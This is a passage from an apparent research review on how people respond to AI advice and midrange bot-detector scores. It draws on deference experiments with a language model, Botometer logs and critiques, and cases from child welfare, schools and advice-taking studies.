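The researchers wanted the AI to be wrong so that they could study blind deference, since following good advice is sensible. They asked about details that people rarely write about online, which a language model would probably make up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong. The first experiment used it live. Later experiments showed one of three wrong answers it had already given to each question. In the last experiment, the answer appeared automatically, as a score would on a bot detector's website.

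The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer and the share they got right. The "paid" groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
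| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

In Experiment 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When participants were not paid for accuracy, the average rating was 30 without the AI and 76 with it. If the ratings are read as percentages, people without the AI were about as confident as they should have been, since 28 percent of their answers were correct. People with the AI were overconfident by 66 points.

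Under the payment rule, people should have answered only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In Experiment 4, people without AI advice got 27 percent right and 34 percent wrong, so they lost 0.7 cents per question on average. People who saw the AI's answers got 14 percent right and 79 percent wrong, and lost 6.5 cents. Both groups would have earned more by writing "I don't know" every time. Payment did make people more careful with the AI. In Experiment 3, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3.

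Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI here can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the advice was wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to fool the AI. Experiments cited in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people rely more on systems they have heard or seen to be accurate, and many participants will have got good answers from chatbots before. Several newer models answered most of these film questions correctly when the researchers tried them. A rational person with that experience might also answer instead of writing "I don't know". The results show how much harm this habit does when the AI is wrong, but not that the habit is unreasonable.

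Copying an answer off the screen is also less work than thinking of one, and blank spaces and random typing counted as "I don't know". Some of the change may be due to convenience rather than less doubt. The rise in confidence is harder to explain this way.

In every experiment, the AI gave a definite answer, never a probability. The same was true of the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, in which suggested tags also raised annotators' confidence. Both studies show that a definite suggestion can replace people's doubt, but neither tested how people respond to an uncertain result, such as a probability of fifty percent.

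### Does a midrange score get ignored, remove doubt or confirm it?

One reading of these experiments is that people discount midrange output and carry on as if they had not seen it. On a rival reading, any output displaces their doubt, because even "50%" looks like the result of an analysis and makes the question seem answerable. There is also a third possibility, which is that people take the score as evidence that the case really is unclear. Each reading makes different predictions about how people who see a score of fifty percent will differ from people who see none:

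| Reading | "I don't know" answers | Confidence | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People discount the score | no change | no change | no change |
| Any output displaces doubt | fewer | higher | further from 50% |
| The score confirms doubt | more | lower | closer to 50% |

The income experiment fits the first reading best. People who saw that the model's confidence was low switched to its answer about as often as people who weren't shown its confidence, or slightly less often. They may still have taken the number into account, because they had to choose one of two answers and could not express any new doubt about their own.

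The deepfake experiment weakly supports the third reading, because accuracy seems to have fallen slightly on most videos with a score of fifty percent, as it would if some people moved to the midpoint. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did worse with uncertain AI predictions, which also counts against the first reading, because the predictions could not have affected radiologists who ignored them.

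The largest effects support the second reading, but they all come from experiments that gave people definite answers. People may drop their doubts when they see a definite answer but keep them when they see a score of fifty percent. That would make the film experiments consistent with the earlier ones.

The experiments also differ in whether people gave an answer before they saw the advice, which could explain part of the contrast. Berger and colleagues' 34 percent switch rate for correct advice comes from people who had already given a different answer. When a second person judged the same cases without seeing the AI's answer or the first person's, they agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time, so most people could reach the correct answer on their own. Asking for a first answer may make any score look less influential than it would be for someone who is still undecided.

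### Designs that could separate the readings

The deepfake data could already provide a partial test. Each of the 50 videos had at least 945 viewers among the people who found the website on their own. About half of these viewers saw the original video, and the rest saw a version that was upside down or partly obscured. The seven videos that scored 0.50 therefore have more than 3,000 judgements of their original versions. People could also show that they were undecided by leaving the slider in the middle.

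If any output removes doubt, people whose first answers were in the middle should have moved away from the middle after seeing a score of fifty percent. If the score confirms doubt, people who started elsewhere should have moved towards the middle. If people discount the score, both groups should mostly have kept their first answers. The main weakness is that everyone saw a score, so there is no comparison group to show how often people change their answers without one.

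A new experiment could add an "I don't know" button for the four groups described earlier (no score, a midrange score, a midrange score with a verdict, and a number participants know is uninformative). A fifth group would see a definite score, such as 95 percent. If the definite score reduced "I don't know" answers but the midrange score alone did not, that would rule out the idea that any output reduces doubt.

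Every group should see the same accounts, because accounts that score 95 percent usually look more like bots than accounts that score 50 percent. Researchers could do this without inventing scores by using two detectors that score the same accounts differently. For a given account, some participants would see one detector's score of 50 percent and others would see the other detector's score of 95 percent. The researchers would have to describe both detectors in the same way.

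Half of each group should answer both before and after seeing the score, and the other half only after. This would show how much answering first protects people from the score's influence. Only some participants should get the confidence question, since it may also affect the result. In the film experiments, people without AI wrote "I don't know" to 17 percent of questions when they also had to rate their confidence, compared with 32 to 44 percent in the other unpaid groups. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence question encouraged guessing.

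With one answer per person, about 20 people per group would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the film experiments, a fall in "I don't know" answers from 35 to 1 percent. A score of fifty percent would probably have a smaller effect. Detecting a fall from 35 to 25 percent with 80 percent power takes about 325 people per group.

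## What records of deployed detection tools show

Botometer's servers recorded queries from people who looked up accounts for their own reasons, unlike participants in experiments, who judge accounts because a researcher asks them to. Elmas analysed the queries from September 2020 to June 2023. These logs show how often users received a midrange score, but it is much harder to find out what they then concluded about the account.

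### The scores that the public saw

The logs contain about 251 million queries, nearly all from researchers and developers who ran long lists of accounts through the service. To isolate members of the public, Elmas removed every requester who had ever sent more than 500 queries in a day. These 4,280 requesters, out of 219,414, had sent 97.5 percent of the queries. Elmas then removed another 76,201 requesters who had sent more than 10 queries with a median gap of under 10 seconds, which is too fast for a person to read the results. They had sent 78 percent of the remaining queries.

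Elmas counted repeated lookups of an account by the same requester on the same day as one check, which left 1,182,588 checks of 834,749 accounts. The median score at an account's first check was 0.35. About 31.5 percent of the accounts scored 0.2 or less and 16.5 percent scored 0.8 or more, so 52 percent fell between the two conventional cut-offs. With two stricter versions of the filters, this share was 53 and 54 percent.

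Much of that range isn't close to fifty percent. But half the accounts scored above 0.35 and about a quarter scored 0.58 or more, so roughly a quarter scored in between. Midrange scores were therefore common for the public, even though the fourth version's scores tend to cluster near the ends of the scale. One likely reason is that people seldom check an account when they already know what it is.

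Accounts that scored a little above the middle of the scale were often heavy retweeters. Retweets made up 57 percent of posts for a typical account with a score around 0.6, compared with 28 percent at the bottom of the scale and 13 percent for scores of 0.95 or more. A person who mostly retweets may look automated to a detector, and also gives it little original writing to analyse.

Even when many people suspected the same account, the score was often inconclusive. On 1,859 occasions, at least five requesters checked the same account on the same day. The 801 accounts involved had a median score of 0.63, and only 28 percent scored 0.8 or more. The largest group, 217 requesters in one day, checked Elon Musk's account, which scored 0.30, during a legal dispute over the number of bots on Twitter.

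Elmas also found that 17.1 percent of checked accounts disappeared from a 1 percent sample of public tweets over the following months, compared with 14.3 percent of accounts that were checked only later. The rate rose with the score up to about the midpoint and then levelled off, so accounts slightly above the middle disappeared about as often as those with very high scores. But disappearing from the sample is a poor sign of being a bot. When Elmas looked up 5,000 of the accounts in August 2026, Twitter (by then called X) had suspended 11 percent of those that had disappeared and 13 percent of those that had not.

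The comparison doesn't show that checking an account made it disappear, and Elmas doesn't claim that it did. People may check accounts that were already likely to disappear. The logs don't record what requesters thought before they saw the score, or whether they muted or reported the account afterwards, so they can't show how much people deferred to the score. The paper doesn't report whether people checked an account again more often after a midrange score. More frequent repeat checks might suggest that the score had left them undecided.

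### The labels that people sent back

After checking an account on Botometer, users could label it "bot", "human" or "cyborg" and explain their choice. They submitted 5,710 responses, about one for every 200 checks. Of the responses, 3,528 (62 percent) were "human", 1,285 were "bot" and 897 were "cyborg".

This resembles the lean towards "human" in experiments, but people's explanations suggest a different cause. The table shows how often they gave the most common types of reason. One explanation could include several reasons.

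| Type of reason | "Human" | "Bot" | "Cyborg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity or ownership of the account | 88% | 3% | 6% |
| Posting behaviour | 10% | 31% | 60% |
| Content of the posts | 6% | 23% | 44% |
| Profile, followers or links to other accounts | 6% | 22% | 40% |

Most people who answered "human" were vouching for themselves or someone they knew. Thirty-five percent asserted their own identity, 28 percent said the account was theirs and 27 percent mentioned a personal connection to its owner. Such people usually know the answer without weighing evidence. They also have a strong motive to object to a high score, while someone who gets the score they expected has little reason to write in. The 62 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how often the public considers a checked account human.

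The people who chose "cyborg" don't seem to have been undecided, although it could look like the natural label for an account in the middle of the scale. They cited posting behaviour, content and links between accounts more often than people who answered "bot" did. About 14 percent pointed to a mismatch between the account's active hours and its stated location, and 7 percent thought someone had taken the account over. Only 5 percent explicitly mentioned mixed signals. The form had no "I don't know" option.

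A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, sorted the explanations into these categories. Two other models sorted 120 of them again, and their results mostly matched, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.86. This agreement between models doesn't show that human readers would sort the explanations the same way.

Elmas doesn't break the labels down by score, so the paper gives no label rate for accounts near 0.5. Even that rate wouldn't show how a midrange score changes people's labels, because everyone who sent feedback had already seen a score. Some of the feedback also influenced later scores, since the training data that Yang and colleagues list for the fourth version include 519 accounts from user feedback. Annotators had labelled 380 of these accounts as human and 139 as bots.

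### How researchers turned scores into verdicts

Researchers who want to count bots need a threshold, while a member of the public can leave an account undecided. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, mention studies with thresholds of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.76. They also quote a warning on Botometer's website that sorting accounts by an arbitrary threshold "is probably not the best way to think about it".

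The threshold of 0.25 applies to the Complete Automation Probability, which assumes that 15 percent of accounts are bots. It corresponds to a score of about 0.65 on a scale that assumes an even mix of bots and humans. The study with the lowest threshold therefore probably required stronger evidence to label an account a bot than the many studies that used a bot score of 0.5.

Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) used the threshold of 0.43 to study 1.2 million tweets with links to popular websites, and estimated that automated accounts had posted two-thirds of the links. In a published explanation, Pew said that whether it is worse to mistake a human for a bot or to miss a bot depends on the purpose. It had maximised accuracy because it wanted to estimate how common bots were overall.

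The threshold that produces the fewest errors doesn't necessarily give the right total number of bots. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and that this threshold misses 30 of them and wrongly flags 60 humans. Researchers using it would count 180 bots, which is 20 percent too many. The total is accurate only when the number of missed bots equals the number of wrongly flagged humans.

*Brexit and bots* (2021), a study of Twitter during a British election, also used 0.43, but as a threshold for the Complete Automation Probability. The researchers chose it so that the top 7 percent of users would count as bots. This fixes the share of bots in advance, though it may be a reasonable way to pick out suspicious accounts and study their behaviour.

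In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) argue that every attempt to measure the share of bots with a threshold relies on circular reasoning. The best threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what the researchers are trying to find out. Researchers who expect more bots will choose a lower threshold and therefore find more. Gallwitz and Kreil argue that counting the accounts labeled as bots could work only if bots and humans hardly ever got similar scores.

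That goes too far, because researchers can correct the count if they know the detector's error rates:

true share of bots = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (hit rate − false positive rate)

If a detector catches 90 percent of bots, wrongly flags 10 percent of humans and flags 22 percent of all accounts, the true share of bots is (0.22 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 15 percent. A different threshold changes all three rates but not the answer. The error rates have to come from the population under study, and small mistakes in them change the estimate considerably. If the detector really flags 15 percent of humans, the same 22 percent implies that only 9 percent of accounts are bots.

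Agreement between two detectors on the share of bots is not a substitute for this correction. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) counted accounts with Botometer scores above 0.5 as bots, which gave a share of 25.3 percent. A second tool, Bot Sentinel, labelled 26.5 percent as bots, and the paper takes this similarity as a sign that Botometer estimates the share correctly. But the tools gave the same label to only 61.9 percent of accounts. If those percentages all refer to the same accounts, two tools assigning labels at random at these rates would agree on 61.6 percent, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.01. The similar totals therefore don't confirm Botometer's estimate. The low agreement doesn't prove Botometer wrong, because Bot Sentinel also looks for trolls and other inappropriate accounts.

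### What people found when they checked the accounts

Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on Twitter accounts whose owners were known. In April 2018, 47 percent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter scored above 0.5. By May 2019, the figure had dropped to 0.4 percent. They suspect that Botometer's developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the improvement is weak evidence that Botometer had become more accurate on other accounts. In the 2019 tests, using the same threshold, Botometer labelled 12 percent of Nobel laureates and 36 percent of staff at the German news agency dpa as bots, and missed 61 percent of the bots listed on Botwiki, a website that collects them.

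The detector's accuracy also depends on which humans it must distinguish from bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months. A randomly chosen bot had a higher average score than a randomly chosen US politician 93 percent of the time, but only 77 percent of the time when the politician was German. Scores also changed enough from day to day to move accounts across even a cautious threshold.

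Politicians and Nobel laureates aren't typical users, so several researchers checked accounts that Botometer had flagged in actual studies. The table combines one check from *Tu crois que c'est vrai?*, Berriche's 2024 French doctoral thesis on fake news, with two by Gallwitz and Kreil and two that they cite from other teams.

| Accounts | Threshold | Flagged accounts checked | Bots or suspected bots |
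|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of German political parties | 0.76 | 109 | 0 |
| US study of tweets about vaccines | 0.5 | 121 | 5 |
| Users discussing masks during the pandemic | not stated | 29 | 0 |
| Users with opinions on vaccines during the pandemic | 0.5 | 68 | 1 |
| French users who had shared fake news | 0.4 | 272 | 11 |

In every sample, at most about 4 percent of the flagged accounts turned out to be bots. Berriche kept all 272 accounts in her data, including the 11 suspected bots, because Botometer had proved so unreliable. Gallwitz and Kreil classed the five automated accounts in the vaccine sample as harmless. One advertised research jobs, and another retweeted every post with the hashtag #GreenEnergy.

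These results are hard to reconcile with calibrated scores and a population that is 15 percent bots. If developers calibrate a score on equal numbers of bots and humans, accounts above 0.5 must contain at least as large a share of bots as the whole population. So if 4 percent of flagged accounts were bots, then bots made up less than 15 percent of these populations, the calibration didn't carry over to them, or reviewers missed some bots.

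Gallwitz and Kreil may well have missed some bots. They looked for odd timing, posts sent through automation software and normal conversations with other users, and an operator who hides automation well would pass such a check. They could often identify an account's owner by name, as with a paediatrician in California and a public health officer in Uganda, and those cases are convincing. They were also testing a tool they had criticised for years, and they don't mention an independent coder.

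None of these checks includes separate results for scores near 0.5. The German sample contained no midrange accounts, because its lowest score was 3.86 out of 5. A lack of data can push an account's score to the top of the scale instead of the middle. More than 20 percent of the 109 accounts in the sample had tweeted only once, and Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet got a score close to the maximum.

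The German accounts also show how much the effect of a threshold depends on the version of the tool. An earlier study by Keller and Klinger used a threshold of 0.76 and reported that 9.9 percent of the parties' followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil applied the same threshold in May 2019, the figure was 51.8 percent. They see no sign that the followers had fundamentally changed, but Botometer's developers had introduced calibrated scores in 2018. The developers warn that results from different versions are usually not comparable, so the same threshold probably selected quite different accounts in the two years.

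### The developers' reply

In their 2022 tutorial, Yang and colleagues accuse unnamed critics of picking small sets of accounts with many false positives to argue that no bot detector works. This is a fair objection to tests on groups such as Nobel laureates, but it does not apply to the German and vaccine samples, for which Gallwitz and Kreil took every 2,500th or 1,500th account from the full list of flagged accounts and published the result for each one. The developers agree that checking accounts by hand is extremely valuable, and ask critics to share their labels so that others can train better detectors.

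Following the advice in the Botometer tutorial would prevent many of the problems described above. Researchers should compare the distribution of scores between groups, such as people who tweet about a topic and a suitable baseline, instead of labelling individual accounts. If they need labels, they should first annotate some accounts from their own data by hand to check whether Botometer works on that data and which threshold suits their purpose. If that isn't feasible, they should repeat the analysis with several thresholds. The tutorial also advises against using a score to justify calling an opponent a bot.

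Comparing the distributions of scores in two groups of accounts makes midrange scores less of a problem, since nobody has to decide whether each account is a bot. But the comparison still depends on the detector making similar errors in both groups. If one group contains more Germans or more people who rarely tweet, it may have higher scores without having more bots.

Pew's director of research, Aaron Smith, also defended conclusions about groups after critics objected to the 2018 study. Silicon Republic quotes him comparing the study to opinion polls, where a few people with unusual views don't invalidate the overall result. The analogy is weak because people with unusual views belong in a poll's total, whereas a human mislabeled as a bot makes the total wrong unless a missed bot offsets the error.

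### A grade lowered after a score of 30.76 percent

When a score is used to judge one person, errors in other cases can't offset a mistake. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* describes a 17-year-old in Maryland who wrote an assignment about the music she listens to. In September 2025 her teacher sent her a screenshot from a detector that gave a 30.76 percent probability that she had used AI. She denied it and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher didn't reply and lowered her grade. After meeting the student's mother in November, the teacher said they had never seen the message. According to the mother, the teacher also no longer believed the student had used AI.

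If 30.76 percent was a calibrated probability, the student had most likely written the text herself. Penalising her would then make sense only if missing a case of AI use were more than 2.25 times as bad as punishing an innocent student (0.6924/0.3076). The detector company Turnitin told NPR that it considers avoiding false accusations more important than catching AI use.

The teacher may have treated any sizeable percentage as evidence of guilt, but may also have suspected the student before running the detector. NPR couldn't interview the teacher, so the score's role in the case is unclear. Such a percentage also means different things in different detectors. Turnitin estimates how much of the text AI probably wrote, while GPTZero estimates how likely it is that AI wrote the text.

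John Grady, a teacher in Ohio, runs every essay through GPTZero and investigates those that score above 50 percent. He checks how long the student spent writing and how many edits they made, and talks to the student if both numbers are low. He estimates that about three-quarters of the students who used AI admit it at this point. A score just above 50 percent therefore leads him to look for better evidence before reaching a verdict, but he doesn't investigate essays that score below the threshold.

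Scores can also change the behaviour of people whose work is scored. The student in Maryland now runs her homework through several detectors before handing it in and rewrites any sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

### Case workers who saw the wrong risk score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how professionals respond to incorrect scores. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. For part of this time some of the inputs were wrong, so the score shown was sometimes too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the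 workers' decisions on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

The tool changed which cases workers investigated, though the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45 percent. Among the cases with the highest correct risk scores, that share rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Yet workers didn't follow the displayed score blindly. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose score was too low, but only about 30 percent of the others. These choices seem to have been good, since more than half of the investigated cases with too low a score went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others in this range.

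De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers could make up for the errors because they heard the call, could look up the correct records and had learned to decide without a score. Someone checking a bot score can read the account's posts, but usually has no training and no better data than the detector has.

This system ranks cases in twenty equal groups, so a score of 10 or 11 means average risk, not a fifty percent chance of harm. The actual probability could be well below that. The result therefore shows how people treat a middling score, but not how they treat a fifty percent probability.

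It also doesn't show that workers noticed anything wrong with the score. Cases with a score that was too low were riskier than their scores indicated, so workers who ignored the score completely would also have investigated more of them. Decisions changed after August 2016, so not everyone ignored the tool all the time, but workers may have relied on it mainly for very high and very low scores. There is no record of what they would have decided about the same call without a score.

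Workers may have investigated more of the cases at the top of the scale because the score persuaded them, or because overriding it took more effort. A score of 18 or more for predicted risk of removal from the home made an investigation "mandatory", and workers then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one. Even so, they investigated only 66 percent of the cases marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those that the software had marked by mistake.

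Researchers could isolate the effect of this rule by comparing cases just below and just above the cut-off. Families with scores of 17 and 18 should be similar, so a jump in investigations between them would be mostly due to the mandatory label and the approval requirement. If enough teachers followed Grady's rule, researchers could use the same method to compare students with GPTZero scores of 49 and 51 percent. This would measure the effect of an institution attaching a consequence to a midrange score, which may differ from how people respond to the score alone.

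## Survey, interview and laboratory evidence on why people hold back

Someone who sees a midrange score and keeps their original answer may distrust the detector, or may trust it but be unwilling to call a stranger a bot. Distrust stops the score from changing how likely they think a bot is, while unwillingness to accuse raises the probability they require before answering "bot". These reasons are hard to tell apart from people's answers alone, so researchers have to ask people why they answered as they did or run experiments that vary one condition at a time.

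### What users of a detector say

Yang and colleagues surveyed visitors to Botometer's website between August and October 2018 and received usable answers from 731 people. More than a third of them used the tool at least once a week. Over 80 percent believed it classified accounts accurately, and over 80 percent found its scores easy to understand. As a group, they were roughly as worried about false accusations as about missed bots, although occasional users worried more about false accusations.

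These answers make distrust look rare, but they come from people who chose to visit the website, and the developers acknowledge that active users were more likely to respond. Someone who had given up on Botometer after an absurd score probably didn't take part. The survey also asked about scores in general, and a user might find 0.1 and 4.8 out of 5 easy to understand but not know what to do with 2.5.

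Users may also find a score easy to understand while misreading it, for example by taking 2.5 out of 5 to mean "half automated". The developers had learned from early feedback that many users misread the score as a probability or a degree of automation, even after the website explained it.

People may also not follow a tool even when they believe it is accurate. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites earlier research in which people stuck with their intuition even though they recognised that another judgement was more likely to be correct. The survey didn't ask users what they did after reading a score.

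### People who have never used one

Few social media users look up bot scores. Botometer's website had a little over 500 visits a day at the time of the survey. Tekin, Gough and Toumazatos (2024) interviewed five students from outside computing for *User Strategies for Social Bot Detection*, a paper written for a University of Maryland course. None knew of any bot detection tool. All five were open to using one, but four wanted it to be convenient and three wanted it to be cheap. Three thought bots were too small a problem to justify a tool, which the interviewers found ironic because all five had called it very important to be able to detect bots.

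The students' views are easier to reconcile given the bots they had met, since people who notice only obvious bots will see little use for a detector. The students recalled anywhere from no encounters to two or three a month, and most of their examples were crude, such as fake giveaways and offers to paint the student's portrait.

The students were also more confident of recognising a bot if they could talk to it. Three would have replied to a suspicious account to see how it reacted, and another would have asked personal questions such as "How do you feel?" Someone who expects to find out by talking to the account has a reason to set aside an inconclusive score, though a bot that runs on a language model can answer such questions fluently. The interviews suggest why people might hold back, but there were only five, and the interviewers recruited mainly through personal contacts, so the study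 can't show how common these reasons are.

Some people may not seek help because they think they don't need it. In *I Have No Idea What a Social Bot Is*, Kats and Sharif (2022) ran an online study with 297 people, most of them young Europeans. About 53 percent thought bots definitely or probably didn't influence them, and one reason they gave was that they could spot bots accurately, while 63 percent thought bots probably or definitely influenced other people. Participants then classified 20 Twitter accounts, half of them bots, from screenshots. They got 68 percent right on average, and nobody got all 20 right.

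The same participants had very different ideas of what a bot is. About 80 percent said they were familiar with the term, but only half mentioned automation when asked to define it. A fifth described bots as "fake" accounts, and 6 percent confused them with other technologies. One participant wondered whether bots were "like clever cookies that influence the content you see". If someone thinks any fake account is a bot, even one a person runs by hand, a detector's "50%" doesn't measure what they want to know. They could reasonably ignore the score without thinking the detector was wrong.

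A definition of bots next to the score might not help much. Halfway through the task, Kats and Sharif showed participants a short explanation of what bots are and what they are for. Accuracy improved only for political bots. For the other accounts, the odds of a correct answer fell by 16 percent, perhaps because people were getting tired. Participants never saw a bot score, so applying the results to midrange scores is an inference.

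In Pew Research Center's 2018 survey *Social Media Bots Draw Public’s Attention and Concern*, two-thirds of Americans had heard of social media bots. Of these, 47 percent were very or somewhat confident they could recognise one, but only 7 percent were very confident. Another 38 percent were not very confident and 15 percent not at all. Americans had been more confident about made-up news in an earlier Pew survey, where 84 percent were at least somewhat confident they could recognise it.

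In the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to use advice. The public's self-doubt should therefore make a detector's score more influential, so it doesn't explain why people would resist a detector. It could well explain why people hesitate to give an account a firm label, especially when the score is near fifty percent.

### "Fifty-fifty" as another way of saying "I don't know"

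When surveys ask people for the probability of an unlikely event, such as dying of breast cancer, an implausibly large number answer 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found in *Fifty-fifty=50%?* that this excess disappeared when people chose from a scale with explicit options instead of supplying their own number. They concluded that some people who answer 50 mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea.

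People who answer "50 percent" because they have no idea can distort an average. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of an event, 80 of them say 5 percent, and the other 20 say 50 because they have no idea. The average is 14 percent, nearly three times what the 80 people with an actual estimate said. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, looked for ways to redistribute these excess 50s over the rest of the scale, since decision analysts who take them literally will get the wrong result.

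These studies of the numbers people give imply that, in experiments on bot scores, a first estimate of "50" can come from someone who has studied the account and found the evidence balanced, or from someone who hasn't formed an opinion. The second person has more reason to follow a detector, but measures of advice-taking don't distinguish between the two.

None of these studies tested whether people also read a detector's "50%" to mean that the result is uninformative. If they do, they will probably treat a score of fifty percent as no advice. That is right if the score was calibrated on equal numbers of bots and humans, but if it was calibrated on a sample with 15 percent bots, they will be ignoring strong evidence of a bot.

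An experiment could test why people ignore scores near 50 percent by comparing their responses to 48, 50 and 53 percent. All three scores leave almost exactly one bit of uncertainty, so a rational reader would treat them nearly the same, but the phrase "fifty-fifty" fits only 50. If people use 48 and 53 but ignore 50, the everyday meaning of the phrase is the likely reason. If they ignore all three, they are more likely responding to weak evidence.

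Researchers could also ask people directly what they think the number means. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 respondents about their own estimates. Respondents judged the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years, and said whether each number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. Researchers could similarly ask participants who see a bot score of fifty percent whether they think it means that the evidence was evenly balanced or that the detector failed to reach a result.

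### Whether people want a definite answer

*Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (Chicago Booth Review, 2020) describes evidence against the common view that people dislike uncertain advice. It quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty "is not what people and organizations want".

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People received advice about an uncertain event, often a sports game later that day, and made a forecast. They then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Gaertig and Simmons varied how confident the adviser sounded separately from how certain the advice was. For example, one adviser might admit to having doubts before predicting a win for the Chicago Cubs, while another might say without hesitation that the Cubs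 had a 57 percent chance of winning.

Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of those who gave a probability, gave a range of outcomes or said one team was "more likely" to win. When choosing between two advisers, more participants picked the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception Chicago Booth Review mentions is that participants disliked the word "probably" when a confident adviser used it.

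A 57 percent chance is close to the middle of the scale, so these results count against the idea that people reject a midrange score merely because it is uncertain. Applying them to scores of exactly fifty percent is an extrapolation, and possibly a large one. A participant who had to predict the winner could use the 57 percent figure to pick the Cubs, whereas a fifty percent chance would not have helped. If people take "50%" to mean "I don't know", the score is closer to the unsure adviser they disliked than to the probability they accepted.

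People may also judge uncertainty about a fact more harshly than uncertainty about the future. Fox and Ülkümen (2011) argue that people behave differently depending on which kind of uncertainty they have in mind. In their example, the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the uncertainty about whether he was inside came mainly from missing knowledge, while the uncertainty about whether the raid would succeed came more from chance.

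The outcome of a baseball game depends partly on events that nobody can know in advance, so even a good adviser may be unable to give a forecast more certain than 57 percent. But a suspicious account already is or isn't a bot, and its operator knows which. People may therefore see a score of fifty percent as a failure to find out, even if the detector is perfectly calibrated. Nobody in the sports experiments faced a question whose answer was already settled, so their tolerance of uncertain forecasts may not carry over to bot detection.

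Most of the 2018 studies measured whether people approved of advice, not whether they used it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between their own numerical forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of the studies that compared advice with and without a confidence interval, participants were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it included one, though not every difference was statistically significant. An interval shows how far off a forecast may be, but the forecast in the middle is still a definite recommendation, unlike a bot score of fifty percent.

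### Preferring one's own opinion

People tend to give advice too little weight compared with their own first opinion. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) calls this egocentric discounting and attributes it to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but lacking the same access to an adviser's reasons. The paper reports three studies of how much weight people gave to advice and a fourth on how much they would pay for it.

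According to Logg and colleagues, people typically move 30 to 35 percent of the way towards advice from another person, although moving halfway would usually make them more accurate. Moving halfway averages the two estimates, which helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one person guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, another guesses 180, and the true weight is 164, their average of 165 is a pound too high.

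The explanation fits bot scores well. A user who suspects an account knows their own reasons, such as a blurry photo or repetitive posts, but sees only a number from the detector. Botometer did provide six subscores, for categories such as timing, content and network, so that users could see which features contributed to the overall score. A user who saw a high score for timing and a low one for content would know that the evidence conflicted. If people discount scores because the reasons are hidden, they should give more weight to a score with this breakdown than to the same score alone.

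However, the benchmark of moving halfway does not apply to midrange scores. Two guesses about a man's weight are estimates of the same quantity, and each may be wrong. A score of fifty percent from a detector calibrated on an even mix of bots and humans leaves the odds unchanged, so a judge who is 80 percent sure of a bot, based on evidence the detector didn't use, should stay at 80 percent. Holding back makes people less accurate when they guess weights, but here it would bring them closer to the right answer.

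The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* offers a broader defence of discounting advice. It accepts that participants in advice experiments would earn more if they listened more, but points out that being too trusting can do them serious harm outside the laboratory. A general caution towards advisers could therefore be sensible even if it loses money in experiments where all the advisers are honest. This argument may be especially relevant to people who look up suspicious accounts, because they are already worried about deception.

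### Losing faith after a mistake

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form opinions of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Machines may lose a good reputation particularly fast. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this in *Algorithm Aversion* with 2,367 participants across five studies.

In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read application data for real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and estimated each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Before the main task, one group saw how accurate the model was on 15 students, another saw how accurate their own forecasts were, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their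 pay for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

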